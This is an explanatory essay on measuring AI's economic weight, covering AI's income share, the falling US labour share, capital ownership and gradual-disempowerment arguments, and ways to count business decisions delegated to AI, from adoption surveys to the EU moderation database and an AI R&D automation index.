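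Replacement cost can badly overstate AI's importance, because firms use cheap AI for many jobs that they would never have paid people $50,000 to do. The measure also assumes that the AI's work is as good as a person's. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the main limit on growth will be the cost of having people verify AI's work, rather than the cost of automation. If someone spends 40 hours checking the AI's work in the example, people earn $2,000 of the $2,500 total cost, or 80%, although AI has replaced 960 of the 1,000 hours. Skipping the check would raise AI's share of the cost to 100%, even if the work was full of errors.

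Withdrawal loss is the hardest to measure because firms rarely stop using a tool just to test the effect. Outages provide some evidence, but a short one shows little about whether a firm could hire and train people if it lost the AI permanently.

### Where the shares go as automation advances

Economic theories differ on whether people's share of income eventually disappears, mostly because they make different assumptions about whether some work that growth requires will always need people.

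Restrepo, who has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work, including physical and social work, with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. An economy can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of hospitality, but not with a fixed amount of energy unless energy becomes ever more valuable. In the model, AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, perhaps with people working alongside it. People may keep some supplementary work because it isn't worth using computing for.

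People still earn wages in this economy, since each hour they work saves some computing. But nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. If H is the computing needed to replicate all human work and Q is the computing available, labour's share cannot exceed

H / (Q + H).

The limit is 50% when Q equals H and 1% when Q is 99 times H. Even so, Restrepo shows that total wages stay at or above their level before AI if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. He acknowledges that this argument fails if AI also competes with people for land or energy, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

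The result describes a limit and does not predict when the economy will approach it. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. By those estimates, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so their combined computing power is still very far below that of eight billion people.

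Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing they require. If the tasks people can do have a maximum complexity, advancing technology eventually automates all of them, but if there is no maximum, some harder work always remains. Aghion, Jones and Jones had already shown in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that machines can take over nearly all tasks without capital's share approaching 100%, because automated tasks become cheap.

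Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, build on this idea of "weak links", tasks that hold back the whole economy because nothing else can stand in for them. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1 and that firms, on average, automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. In past US growth, they found that the productivity of capital rose at least five percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general productivity combined, so a task keeps getting cheaper once machines do it. They describe their figures as very preliminary.

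*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one of Restrepo's assumptions. Tasks that need senses and movement still require a lot of computation, and Bara allows for some essential physical work that cannot be automated. Labour's share of income then settles above zero.

| Theory | Assumption about human tasks | Where the shares go |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | AI can do all work, and computing grows without limit | Labour's share falls to zero |
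| Jones and Tonetti, full automation | None remain | Labour's share falls to zero |
| Jones and Tonetti, baseline | They dwindle but never disappear | Capital's share stays near one-third |
| Jones and Tonetti, incomplete automation | Some remain permanently | Capital's share falls to zero |
| Bara | Some essential physical work remains | Labour's share settles above zero |

A high labour share can mean that people are doing work machines will never do, or that they are doing work machines cannot do yet. Restrepo considers a transition in which computing is plentiful and each advance in software automates a task overnight. Workers with a scarce skill earn a premium until AI learns the last task that needs it, and then their pay drops at once to the cost of the computing that would replace them. The labour share could still be high just before such a drop, so it may give little warning.

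### Estimates from data

No statistics office or research team appears to have published a measured factor share for AI. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels looked instead for indirect effects on industries and found signs that AI raises productivity and saves on inputs. The results were less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

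Some models use a value for AI's share of income that looks like an estimate but was chosen to run the model, not measured. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, for example, has AI earning 20.6% of the combined income of AI and labour, which works out at about 14% of all income.

Bontadini and colleagues come closer by measuring the share of US business income that went to computers, software and related research from 1987 to 2024. The software share began to rise sharply in 2017, mostly within the industries that produce software. Digital capital's share rose only modestly in the rest of the economy, though the increase is noticeably larger once cloud payments are added back. The series doesn't separate AI from other software, and the rise began five years before ChatGPT.

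Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP, about 0.8% of US GDP in 2025, is the closest figure for AI itself, though it includes computing that nobody sells. Its figure for AI services in the United States is $164bn, while Bontadini and colleagues estimate worldwide revenue from AI software and services at only $72bn, or $206bn with the AI features and agents built into older software. Each of these figures equals less than 1% of US GDP, but none includes any extra profits at firms that use AI.

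Bontadini and colleagues recommend tracking AI's income share together with its price. In the formula above, the ratio of AI's income to labour's income changes in proportion to

(w/r)^(σ − 1),

where w is the wage and r is the cost of using one unit of AI. If AI becomes four times cheaper relative to wages, the ratio halves at an elasticity of 0.5 and quadruples at an elasticity of 2.

Estimates of how quickly AI's price is falling differ widely. Bontadini and colleagues compared leading models from March 2023 to March 2026 and found that prices, adjusted for capability, fell by 38.5% a year. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of a sixteenfold yearly fall is equivalent to about 94%. Because AI is getting cheaper quickly on either estimate, a rise in its income relative to labour's would suggest that it is replacing people easily, spreading to new tasks or both, while a fall in its relative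 income would suggest that it is mainly getting cheaper at work it already does. But firms take time to reorganise around a new technology, so early figures are likely to understate the eventual change.

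## Using the labour share and the ownership of income

AI's factor share is hard to measure, but statistics offices have published the labour share for decades. A lasting fall in the labour share may mean that the economy depends less on people's work. In September 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the US labour share at 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI is one of many possible causes of the low figure, which also depends on how statisticians calculate it.

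### Choices that change the number

In a hypothetical economy with value added of 100, employees receive 55 in wages and benefits, and self-employed people earn 10. The remaining 35 is gross profit, of which 15 covers depreciation, meaning the wear and ageing of buildings, machines and software.

| Version | Calculation | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 55 ÷ 100 | 55% |
| Self-employed income left out of the total | 55 ÷ 90 | 61% |
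| Self-employed income counted as pay | 65 ÷ 100 | 65% |
| Net of depreciation | 55 ÷ 85 | 65% |
| Net, with self-employed income left out | 55 ÷ 75 | 73% |

**Self-employment.** A self-employed plumber's income pays partly for her work and partly for her van and tools. The unadjusted labour share counts none of it as pay. Excluding self-employment income from total income assumes that it splits between work and capital as other income does. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) instead values self-employed people's work at the hourly pay of employees. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) traced about a third of the published decline over the previous quarter-century to the way BLS estimates this income.

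The labour share also leaves out much of what partners in law firms and hedge funds earn, because the Commerce Department counts it as profit. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, describes decades of growth in businesses that pay their owners this way. Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026) calls the pattern fairly stable. If so, it makes the labour share lower but doesn't explain why it fell.

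**Depreciation.** Owners can't spend the income that covers depreciation without letting their equipment run down, so the labour share net of depreciation better describes how workers and owners divide what is left. The choice between gross and net matters more as firms buy more computers, which wear out quickly. Suppose total income stays at 100 while pay falls from 55 to 53 and depreciation rises from 15 to 19. The gross labour share falls from 55% to 53%, but the net share rises from 64.7% to 65.4%. The gross share is the better guide to how much firms depend on people, because a firm that spends more on replacing chips and less on staff needs people less.

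Depreciation doesn't fully account for the decline in the US labour share. It takes up nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income, according to a Tax Foundation estimate cited by Texas Border Business. But the share of net income going to profits, interest and rents, after subtracting depreciation and taxes, still rose from about 17% in 2000 to 22.6% recently.

**Whole economy or business sector.** Most of the value added by government is pay, which raises the labour share of the whole economy. Housing lowers it, because national accounts include the rent homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes, and producing that income takes almost no labour. Adding 10 of housing income to the example cuts the labour share from 55% to 50%. BLS's headline figure covers businesses outside farming and excludes government and owner-occupied homes.

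**Stock-based pay.** US statistics generally count stock options as pay when employees exercise them. If an engineer receives options in 2024 and exercises them in 2027, they add to the labour share three years late, by an amount that depends on the share price. If she then keeps the shares and they double in value, national income doesn't include the gain. The timing matters for AI companies because they pay many of their staff partly in shares.

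Treating software and research as investment raises value added but leaves pay unchanged, so the labour share falls. If companies in the example do 5 of research that used to count as a running cost, value added becomes 105 and the labour share drops to 52%. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that this treatment accounts for the entire long-run US decline. Their result depends on the official convention that all the added income belongs to capital. If part of it rewards the researchers, for example through shares in the company, the true decline is between zero and the official figure.

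### The latest figures

The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives BLS's preliminary figure for the labour share in the third quarter as 53.0%, again the lowest in the series. BLS must therefore have revised the second quarter's record of 52.8% upwards. It revised the first quarter downwards, from 54.1% in Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* to 53.7% in Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). Because revisions can be this large, a change of a few tenths of a point in one quarter is too small to mean much, even if it sets a record.

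Figures for the whole economy differ from the BLS number, although journalists and officials often describe that number as a share of GDP or national income. According to the Hindustan Times, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970. Gross domestic income adds up what everyone earns from production and in theory equals GDP. This year is on course to be the first since at least 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

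Workers' share of income fell over the year to the third quarter, but The Tribune reports that their hourly compensation rose 1.0% after inflation.

The labour share has also fallen outside the United States. Karabarbounis and Neiman found in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that it had fallen since the early 1980s in most countries and industries. The International Labour Organization estimated in September 2024 that the worldwide share had fallen by 1.6 percentage points since 2004. Its figures include an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, so the levels shouldn't be compared with the American ones. Including these earnings makes a big difference in countries with many small farmers and traders.

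### Why the labour share fell before AI

Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market* (2026) reports a speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Barr said the US labour share stayed between 60% and 65% for decades after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. He attributed some of the fall to how the share is measured, but said a clear downward trend remains after adjusting for this.

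Economists disagree about the cause:

- **Cheaper capital goods.** Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the global decline to the falling price of investment goods, especially computers, which led firms to use more capital and less labour.
- **Large firms.** Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that sales had shifted towards very productive companies that spend little of their revenue on wages. The typical company's labour share changed much less.
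- **Trade.** Elsby and colleagues considered offshoring the leading candidate. A company that moves assembly abroad keeps its patents and profits at home but not its assembly workers' wages.
- **Housing.** Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, found that the whole increase in capital's net share since 1948 came from housing. In Britain, according to IPPR's *Owning the Future*, the value of land has more than quintupled since 1995.
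- **Bargaining power and taxes.** Unions have lost members, and many governments have cut taxes on capital, which makes machines cheaper relative to staff.

These explanations overlap, and some apply only to certain versions of the labour share. Housing, for example, can explain a fall in the whole-economy figure but very little of the fall in the BLS figure, which excludes owner-occupied homes. The estimates also can't be added up, because just two of them, for cheaper capital goods and the accounting treatment of research, would together explain one and a half times the decline.

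The argument over whether cheaper capital goods reduced the labour share matters most for AI, because the answer depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated it at about 1.25, while Bontadini and colleagues estimated 0.54. If the lower estimate is right, the decline in the labour share needs another explanation, and there is less reason to expect cheap AI to continue it unless AI also spreads to new tasks.

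Most of the decline in the labour share happened before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent productivity gains owe little to AI so far and come from a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also concluded that the pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

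The labour share has fallen especially steeply since the start of 2025, and AI may have contributed by making a few companies extremely profitable. The Hindustan Times reports that domestic corporate profits reached a record 13.2% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. Information-technology companies now account for about 30% of the earnings of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, up from less than 20%. These companies need few workers. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees.

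### A pattern that would point to AI

The boom in building AI can lower the labour share without AI replacing anyone. The table shows a hypothetical economy with three groups of industries, and each cell gives pay out of value added.

| | At the start | Chip boom | Office work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 1 of 5 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
| Office industries | 15 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
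| Everything else | 42 of 70 | 39 of 65 | 42 of 70 |
| **Labour share** | **58%** | **56%** | **56%** |

In the chip boom, each group's labour share stays the same, and the national share falls because the group with the lowest labour share has grown. When AI automates office work, the labour share of the office industries drops from 60% to 52%. The national share is 56% in both cases, so only the industry figures can distinguish the two.

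The industry groups in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) would suit this test. The paper classes information, finance, and professional and business services as highly exposed to AI, and construction, utilities, transport and hospitality as barely exposed. Productivity grew faster in the highly exposed group, but without any clear break in trend. The same comparison for the labour share would suggest AI was the cause if pay fell as a share of value added mainly in the highly exposed group, and if the gap between the two groups began to widen only once firms in that group were using AI heavily. Soto and colleagues warn that exposed industries may already have been on a different path, so the comparison has to include the years before AI.

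If firms rent AI, their labour shares would understate the shift from wages to AI. Suppose an insurer has value added of 100, pays 60 in wages, and then uses AI to do work that cost 10 of that. If it owns the system, its labour share falls from 60% to 50%. If it instead pays a cloud company 10 for the AI, its value added drops to 90, and its labour share falls only to 50 ÷ 90, or 56%.

Comparing occupations would help too, because people can lose income without losing work. In the Hindustan Times, Karabarbounis argues that AI could already be lowering the labour share because it can do some of the tasks of highly paid workers. A computer science graduate might find a job that pays less than she expected, which employment statistics would miss. Soto and colleagues cite evidence that firms have mostly slowed their hiring, so counting only layoffs would miss some of the early effect on young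 workers. Both effects would show up as falling pay and fewer openings in occupations exposed to AI, compared with other occupations in the same industry.

### The objection that people also own capital

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commentary on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that a falling labour share would matter less if people received the income anyway, as owners. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to human owners, so the labour share could be zero while people received 100% of income. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax their wages and give the money to people. Competition also doesn't force anyone to hand over property. For example, an owner can let AI run a business without oversight and still keep the profits.

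This is a good reason not to treat the labour share as a measure of what humanity as a whole controls. Even according to the commentary, however, only a small fraction of people would own much capital, and economic power would probably become highly concentrated among them.

Ownership is already very unequal. CNBC's *The wealth of the top 1% reaches a record $52 trillion* (2025) reports that the wealthiest tenth of Americans hold over 87% of company shares and mutual funds. The Ritz Herald's *Typical U.S. Family Income Jumps 7 Percent While the Average Falls*, on the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of family finances, reports that 56% of families own stock, directly or through funds, and that their median holding is $77,400. At a 4% return, that holding would bring in about $3,100 a year, while the median family's income is $82,200, so a typical shareholder could not come close to living on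 dividends.

Growth might not close the wealth gap. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that inequality would stay fixed if AI did all the work, including founding companies, because everyone would have an equally good AI investment adviser and earn the same return. A person with $10,000 and a person with $10 million could both become a hundred times richer, and the second would still own a thousand times as much.

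A person can also own a business without directing it, like the owner of the furniture business who signs the AI's plans without reading them. In *Property and Political Power*, Claassen (2021) argues that property gives its owner political power only if the owner can decide how to invest it. The sole owner of a factory can close it or change what it makes. Someone with the same wealth in a pension fund receives the income but makes none of these decisions.

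### The landed aristocracy

In *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Millidge examines an example Duvenaud also used, the landowning aristocrats who missed out on industrial wealth. They held most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed huge investment, so they should have been ideally placed to profit. But within 100 to 200 years they were at best a minor force, even in many countries where nobody took their land by violence.

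Millidge gives several reasons. The valuable capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, and new companies made most of the gains. Aristocrats could not buy a share of everything, because many factory owners started with a small loan and expanded by reinvesting their profits. Landowners knew well what a field would yield but had little idea what a factory on it would earn, so they charged too little rent to capture the gains. Investors who did buy into the new companies knew much less about them than the managers did.

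Because of such leaks, he argues, the original owners' share must shrink with every round of growth. How fast depends on the size of the leak. Suppose the economy doubles each round and the original owners, who start with everything, keep 90% of the gains on their capital. Their share is multiplied by 0.95 each time:

(1 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.95.

After 14 doublings they own just under half of the economy, though they are about 8,000 times richer than at the start. If they keep 99% of the gains, as in one of Millidge's illustrations, their share takes almost 140 doublings to fall that far. Millidge is right that their share shrinks if they keep anything less than all of the gains, but at 99% the decline would hardly matter for centuries at any familiar rate of growth.

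One reader of the post objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another replied that this counts only the families that survived. A third argued that if AI systems reliably served their owners, people would probably keep most of the capital, like aristocrats whose industrialists and workers were all devoted to enriching them.

The aristocrats lost their position to other people, so their history is better evidence that present owners can lose control than that people in general will. For humanity as a whole to lose its capital in the same way, AI systems would have to own property themselves, or people would have to own it in name only.

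### Wealth and consumption outside the top

How much a falling labour share matters depends on ownership, so the labour share needs to be read alongside other measures. One is the share of wealth held by households below the top of the wealth distribution. The Federal Reserve's estimates of this share go back to 1989, and Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics uses its data to estimate households' shares of consumer spending.

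| US indicator | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth of the top 1% | 22.8% (1989) | 31.7% (third quarter of 2025) |
| Wealth of the bottom 90% | 39.2% (1989) | 33% (second quarter of 2025) |
| Consumer spending by the bottom 90% of earners | Higher in every earlier year since 1989 | 50.8% (second quarter of 2025) |

The 1989 figures come from Duren's *As the 1 percent get richer* (2026), and the latest wealth share of the top 1% comes from CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap* (2026). The other two figures are from CNBC, which also reports that the top 1% held 28% of wealth in 2000, so more than half of the rise in its share since 1989 happened before 2000.

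Wealth shares move with the stock market. In The Straits Times' *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*, the economist Moritz Kuhn describes inequality as a race between the stock market, where the rich keep much of their wealth, and the housing market, where most other families keep theirs. A crash in share prices would raise the bottom 90%'s share of wealth without giving them any more say over the economy. The trend over a decade is therefore a safer guide than the change during a boom.

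Consumption is a closer measure of influence, because firms make what people will pay for. Zandi estimates that the bottom nine-tenths of earners now account for barely half of consumer spending. But his figure leaves out other spending, such as companies' investment. If companies spent far more on data centres while consumer spending stayed the same, each household's share of consumption would not change, but a smaller share of the economy would serve households. His figure should therefore be reported alongside consumption's share of GDP.

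### Income in AI-heavy and human-centred industries

Kulveit and colleagues also proposed comparing industries that rely heavily on AI with those that rely on people. With Soto and colleagues' groups, this comparison is the total value added in the highly exposed industries divided by the total in the barely exposed ones. If the first group produces 40 and the second 20, the ratio is 2. If the first group grows to 50 while the second stays at 20, the ratio rises to 2.5.

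Nobody appears to publish this ratio regularly. The closest current figure is technology companies' 30% share of S&P 500 earnings, which covers only profits and includes earnings from abroad. The ratio can also mislead because exposure describes what AI could do in an industry, not how much the industry uses it. A bank where people make every loan decision still counts as AI-heavy. The ratio may also fall as AI takes on more work, because the price of that work falls. Splitting each group's income into pay and profit would make the ratio much more informative.

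### Government revenue from work

If AI made governments less dependent on people's taxes, as Kulveit's comparison with oil states suggests, a smaller share of their revenue should come from those taxes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the same comparison in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia. The comparison works better for political influence than for welfare, because the Saudi state spends heavily on its citizens but gives them very little say in how it governs.

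The indicator is revenue from taxes on work divided by all government revenue. The exact share is hard to calculate because income tax falls on both wages and investment income, but tax receipts give a range. In the 2024 fiscal year, payroll taxes brought in about 35% of US federal revenue and personal income tax about half, so the share from work was between about 35% and 85%. It was probably much nearer 85%, since wages make up most of the income people declare.

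Irwin and colleagues quote a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly taxable labour income shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when the labour share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and about 10% when it is 10%. Governments with large budgets would need other sources of revenue long before wages disappeared.

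The share of government revenue that comes from taxing work can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a cut in payroll tax or a rise in tariffs. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, which could replace lost income tax and pay for public services. Revenue from such a tax should be grouped with oil money in this indicator, even if the government spends all of it on its people, because the state would still have less need of its citizens' work.

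## Counting the decisions that companies leave to AI

Income statistics can't show whether a company's owners and managers still make its decisions. Kulveit and colleagues proposed a more direct measure, the fraction of corporate decisions that AI systems make. The most useful version would be the fraction of major decisions made primarily by AI. No statistics office appears to publish such a figure. An office that wanted to would first have to define "decision", "major" and "primarily", and reasonable definitions give very different results.

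### One firm, four answers

Suppose a retailer's AI system changes prices a million times in a year, affecting $20m, while its managers make 200 budget decisions covering $980m. AI's share of the firm's decisions is

Σ wᵢaᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ,

where aᵢ is 1 if AI made decision i and 0 if a person did, and wᵢ is the weight that decision i gets. If every decision has a weight of 1, AI's share is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,200, or 99.98%. If the weight is the money affected, AI's share is 2%.

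| What counts as a decision | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every choice, equally | 1,000,000 | 200 | 99.98% |
| Every choice, by money affected | $20m | $980m | 2% |
| Only choices worth $100,000 or more | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| The year's pricing as one decision | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |

In the last row, the million price changes count as one decision, the choice of a pricing strategy. If a manager chose the strategy and the AI only applies it, even that decision is the manager's.

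Weighting decisions by money is better than counting them, but it has problems too. If managers approve a $50m advertising budget and an AI system then chooses how to spend all of it, adding their decisions together counts the same $50m twice. The amount of money affected also exaggerates how much choice the AI had. If the retailer's system can move prices by at most 5%, it controls about $1m of the $20m. The dollar amount also doesn't show how easily a firm can undo a decision. The retailer can reverse a bad price within the hour, but closing a factory is usually permanent.

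Many firms already have a workable definition of a "major" decision. They keep a schedule of who may approve what. For example, a department head may be able to commit $50,000, the finance chief $5m, and only the board more than that. A researcher could call a decision major if the schedule reserves it for senior managers or the board. This rule would miss policies made up of small decisions. A bank that lets AI decide 100,000 small loans has handed over much of its lending policy, even though no single loan would reach the board. Researchers would therefore need to group similar small decisions before applying the threshold.

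### What "primarily" means

AI can advise on a decision, make it with human approval, or make it alone. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, offers a scale for the stages in between. Epoch AI designed the scale to track the automation of AI research, but its levels would suit most office work.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
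| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as they did before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the calls and join the pieces |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

A strict reading of "made primarily by AI" would start at level 5, because people still approve the output at level 4. A looser reading would include level 4, since a person who approves nearly everything may be deciding very little. The right reading depends on whether the approval is effective.

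The levels describe who does the work, which can differ from who has authority. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, an AI system rejects 480 of them, and a manager interviews the remaining 20 and picks one. The personnel file records a human decision, but the AI decided the outcome for 96% of the applicants, and nobody at the firm considered them. A fair record would list who set the criteria, who narrowed the options, who made the final choice and who could have reversed it.

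### What adoption surveys count

The most widely reported evidence about AI in companies comes from business surveys, which measure AI use. The best known is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers about 1.2 million employers and comes out every two weeks. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to July 2026.

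Much of the longer-run rise comes from a change in the question's wording. As Goldschlag explains in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, the bureau used to ask whether a business used AI in producing goods and services. In November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the share of businesses reporting use rose from 10% to 17%. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

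The figure was about 4% in late 2023, so a chart that joined the answers to the two questions would show a rise of 18 percentage points by July 2026. About 6 of those points came before the question changed, 7 from the change itself and 5 afterwards. Only 10 to 15% of the firms in each panel respond. That still gives tens of thousands of answers nationally, but the figures for small states and industries are noisy.

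Even a consistent count of AI-using firms over time would not measure how much authority those firms give to AI. A bakery that uses AI counts as one firm, and so does a lender whose AI system accepts or refuses every borrower. Some firms also use AI without knowing it, because a supplier has built it into their software.

An occasional supplement to the Census survey comes a little closer to counting these decisions. Goldschlag cites results showing that 44% of AI-using firms used AI to augment their workers and 10% used it to replace tasks. Of the firms that replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a "small number". If those proportions held in February 2026, when 18% of firms used AI, about 1.8% of all firms had replaced any tasks with AI and about 0.5% had replaced more than a few. These figures count tasks rather than decisions, but they show that the share of firms using AI reveals little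 about what those firms have handed over to it.

Researchers could learn more about who decides by asking executives. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American financial executives about AI investment, productivity and staffing. More than half of their companies had invested in AI by the end of 2025, roughly three times the Census rate of AI use. The two figures are compatible because one measures investment and the other use, and because 22% of the surveyed companies had at least 500 employees, a much larger proportion than in the economy as a whole.

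A yes-or-no question about AI investment also misses large differences in how much companies invest. In the executives' answers, the median company expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, but a few very large investors pulled the mean up to $8.3m. Those investors and firms with a handful of subscriptions all count as having invested.

### Delegated and collaborative use

A company's own records could come much closer to showing who made each decision. Purchasing systems, code repositories and loan files often note who approved each step and when. But companies seldom publish these records, and the person named in an entry may not have made the decision. If an AI assistant approves invoices through a manager's account, for example, the log lists the manager as the approver.

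AI providers can see what users ask their systems to do. The January 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) analysed conversations with the company's Claude models from November 2025. It classes use as automated when people delegate a task, for example by asking for a finished translation, and as augmented when they work on the task with Claude, for example by redrafting a contract over ten messages or asking for an explanation of a clause.

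In that edition, collaborative use made up just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Automated use made up most of the traffic from Anthropic's programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The difference arises partly because some of that software runs with nobody present to collaborate, such as a program that sends Claude 10,000 invoices overnight.

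Whether a conversation counts as delegation or collaboration is a decent guide to how much the person participated, but a poor guide to who had authority. A shop owner who has Claude translate a sign has delegated the whole task but given up nothing that matters to her. If she instead spends an hour discussing with Claude whether to close a branch, and then does what it suggested, the conversation counts as collaboration, even though Claude may have settled her most important decision of the year.

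The provider also rarely learns what happened next. If Claude drafts a redundancy plan, the transcript could look the same whether the board rejects the plan or adopts it unchanged. A conversation about a birthday card counts as much as one about a merger. Anthropic measures the autonomy people give Claude by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, so the results also depend on how well Claude judges the transcripts.

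Providers get a fuller view from coding agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions, because they can observe the agents' work. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 users of Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic reported that among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were giving more autonomy to models that were already capable of using it.

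The same study found that experienced users let the agent act without individual approval more often, but also interrupted it more. Instead of approving each routine action, they may be focusing on the moments when something goes wrong, as an experienced manager does with a trusted employee. If we counted only approvals, these users would appear to be giving up control.

### Europe's record of moderation decisions

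Disclosure laws can produce records that companies would not volunteer. Under EU data protection law, people can ask whether a company made a significant decision about them by automated means alone, but the answers go to individuals and nobody adds them up. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons (Article 17) and send that statement to a public database run by the European Commission (Article 24). Small platforms don't have to submit statements to the database.

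Each record in the Digital Services Act Transparency Database includes the kind of content, the rule it broke, the restriction and the dates. One field records whether the platform detected the content by automated means, and another records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. Separate fields are useful because a filter might flag a video that a person then watches and removes. The record for that video should read "yes" for automated detection and "not automated" for the decision.

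The Commission publishes the records, so anyone can calculate the fully automated share for a given platform and period. A combined share for all platforms is much less informative, because it depends on how each one splits its work into statements. Suppose a shopping site files 100m statements, 90% of them fully automated, and a social network files 10m, 10% of them fully automated. The combined share is 83%. If the shopping site starts filing one statement for every ten listings it removes from the same seller, it will file 10m statements. If 90% of those are still fully automated, the combined share drops to 50%, even though neither platform has changed how it moderates.

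The records' accuracy also depends on the platforms' reporting. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), compared 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. A substantial fraction of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. Reporting may have improved since then, but a sudden change in one platform's automated share is still as likely to reflect a change in how it reports as a change in how it moderates.

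A larger gap is that the law requires platforms to report only restrictions, so the database omits every post that an automated system examined and left alone, and all choices about what to recommend. An automated decision can also come from a simple list of banned words rather than AI. The database is still the closest thing to an official count of decisions by machines, and other regulators could copy the way it separates detection from decision. They would also need to measure how important each decision was, for example by recording how many people had seen the post or whether someone relied on the account for income.

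### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own staff's work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype, the R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. The share of work that Claude "leads", level 4 on the scale, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

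AI was at least a collaborator (level 3 or above) in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached level 5. The share done "primarily" by AI is therefore 0%, 26% or over 90%, depending on whether "primarily" starts at level 5, 4 or 3. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026), an Associated Press report, put "collaboration" at about 90%, but that figure includes the work Claude leads. Level 3 alone accounts for roughly two-thirds of the work.

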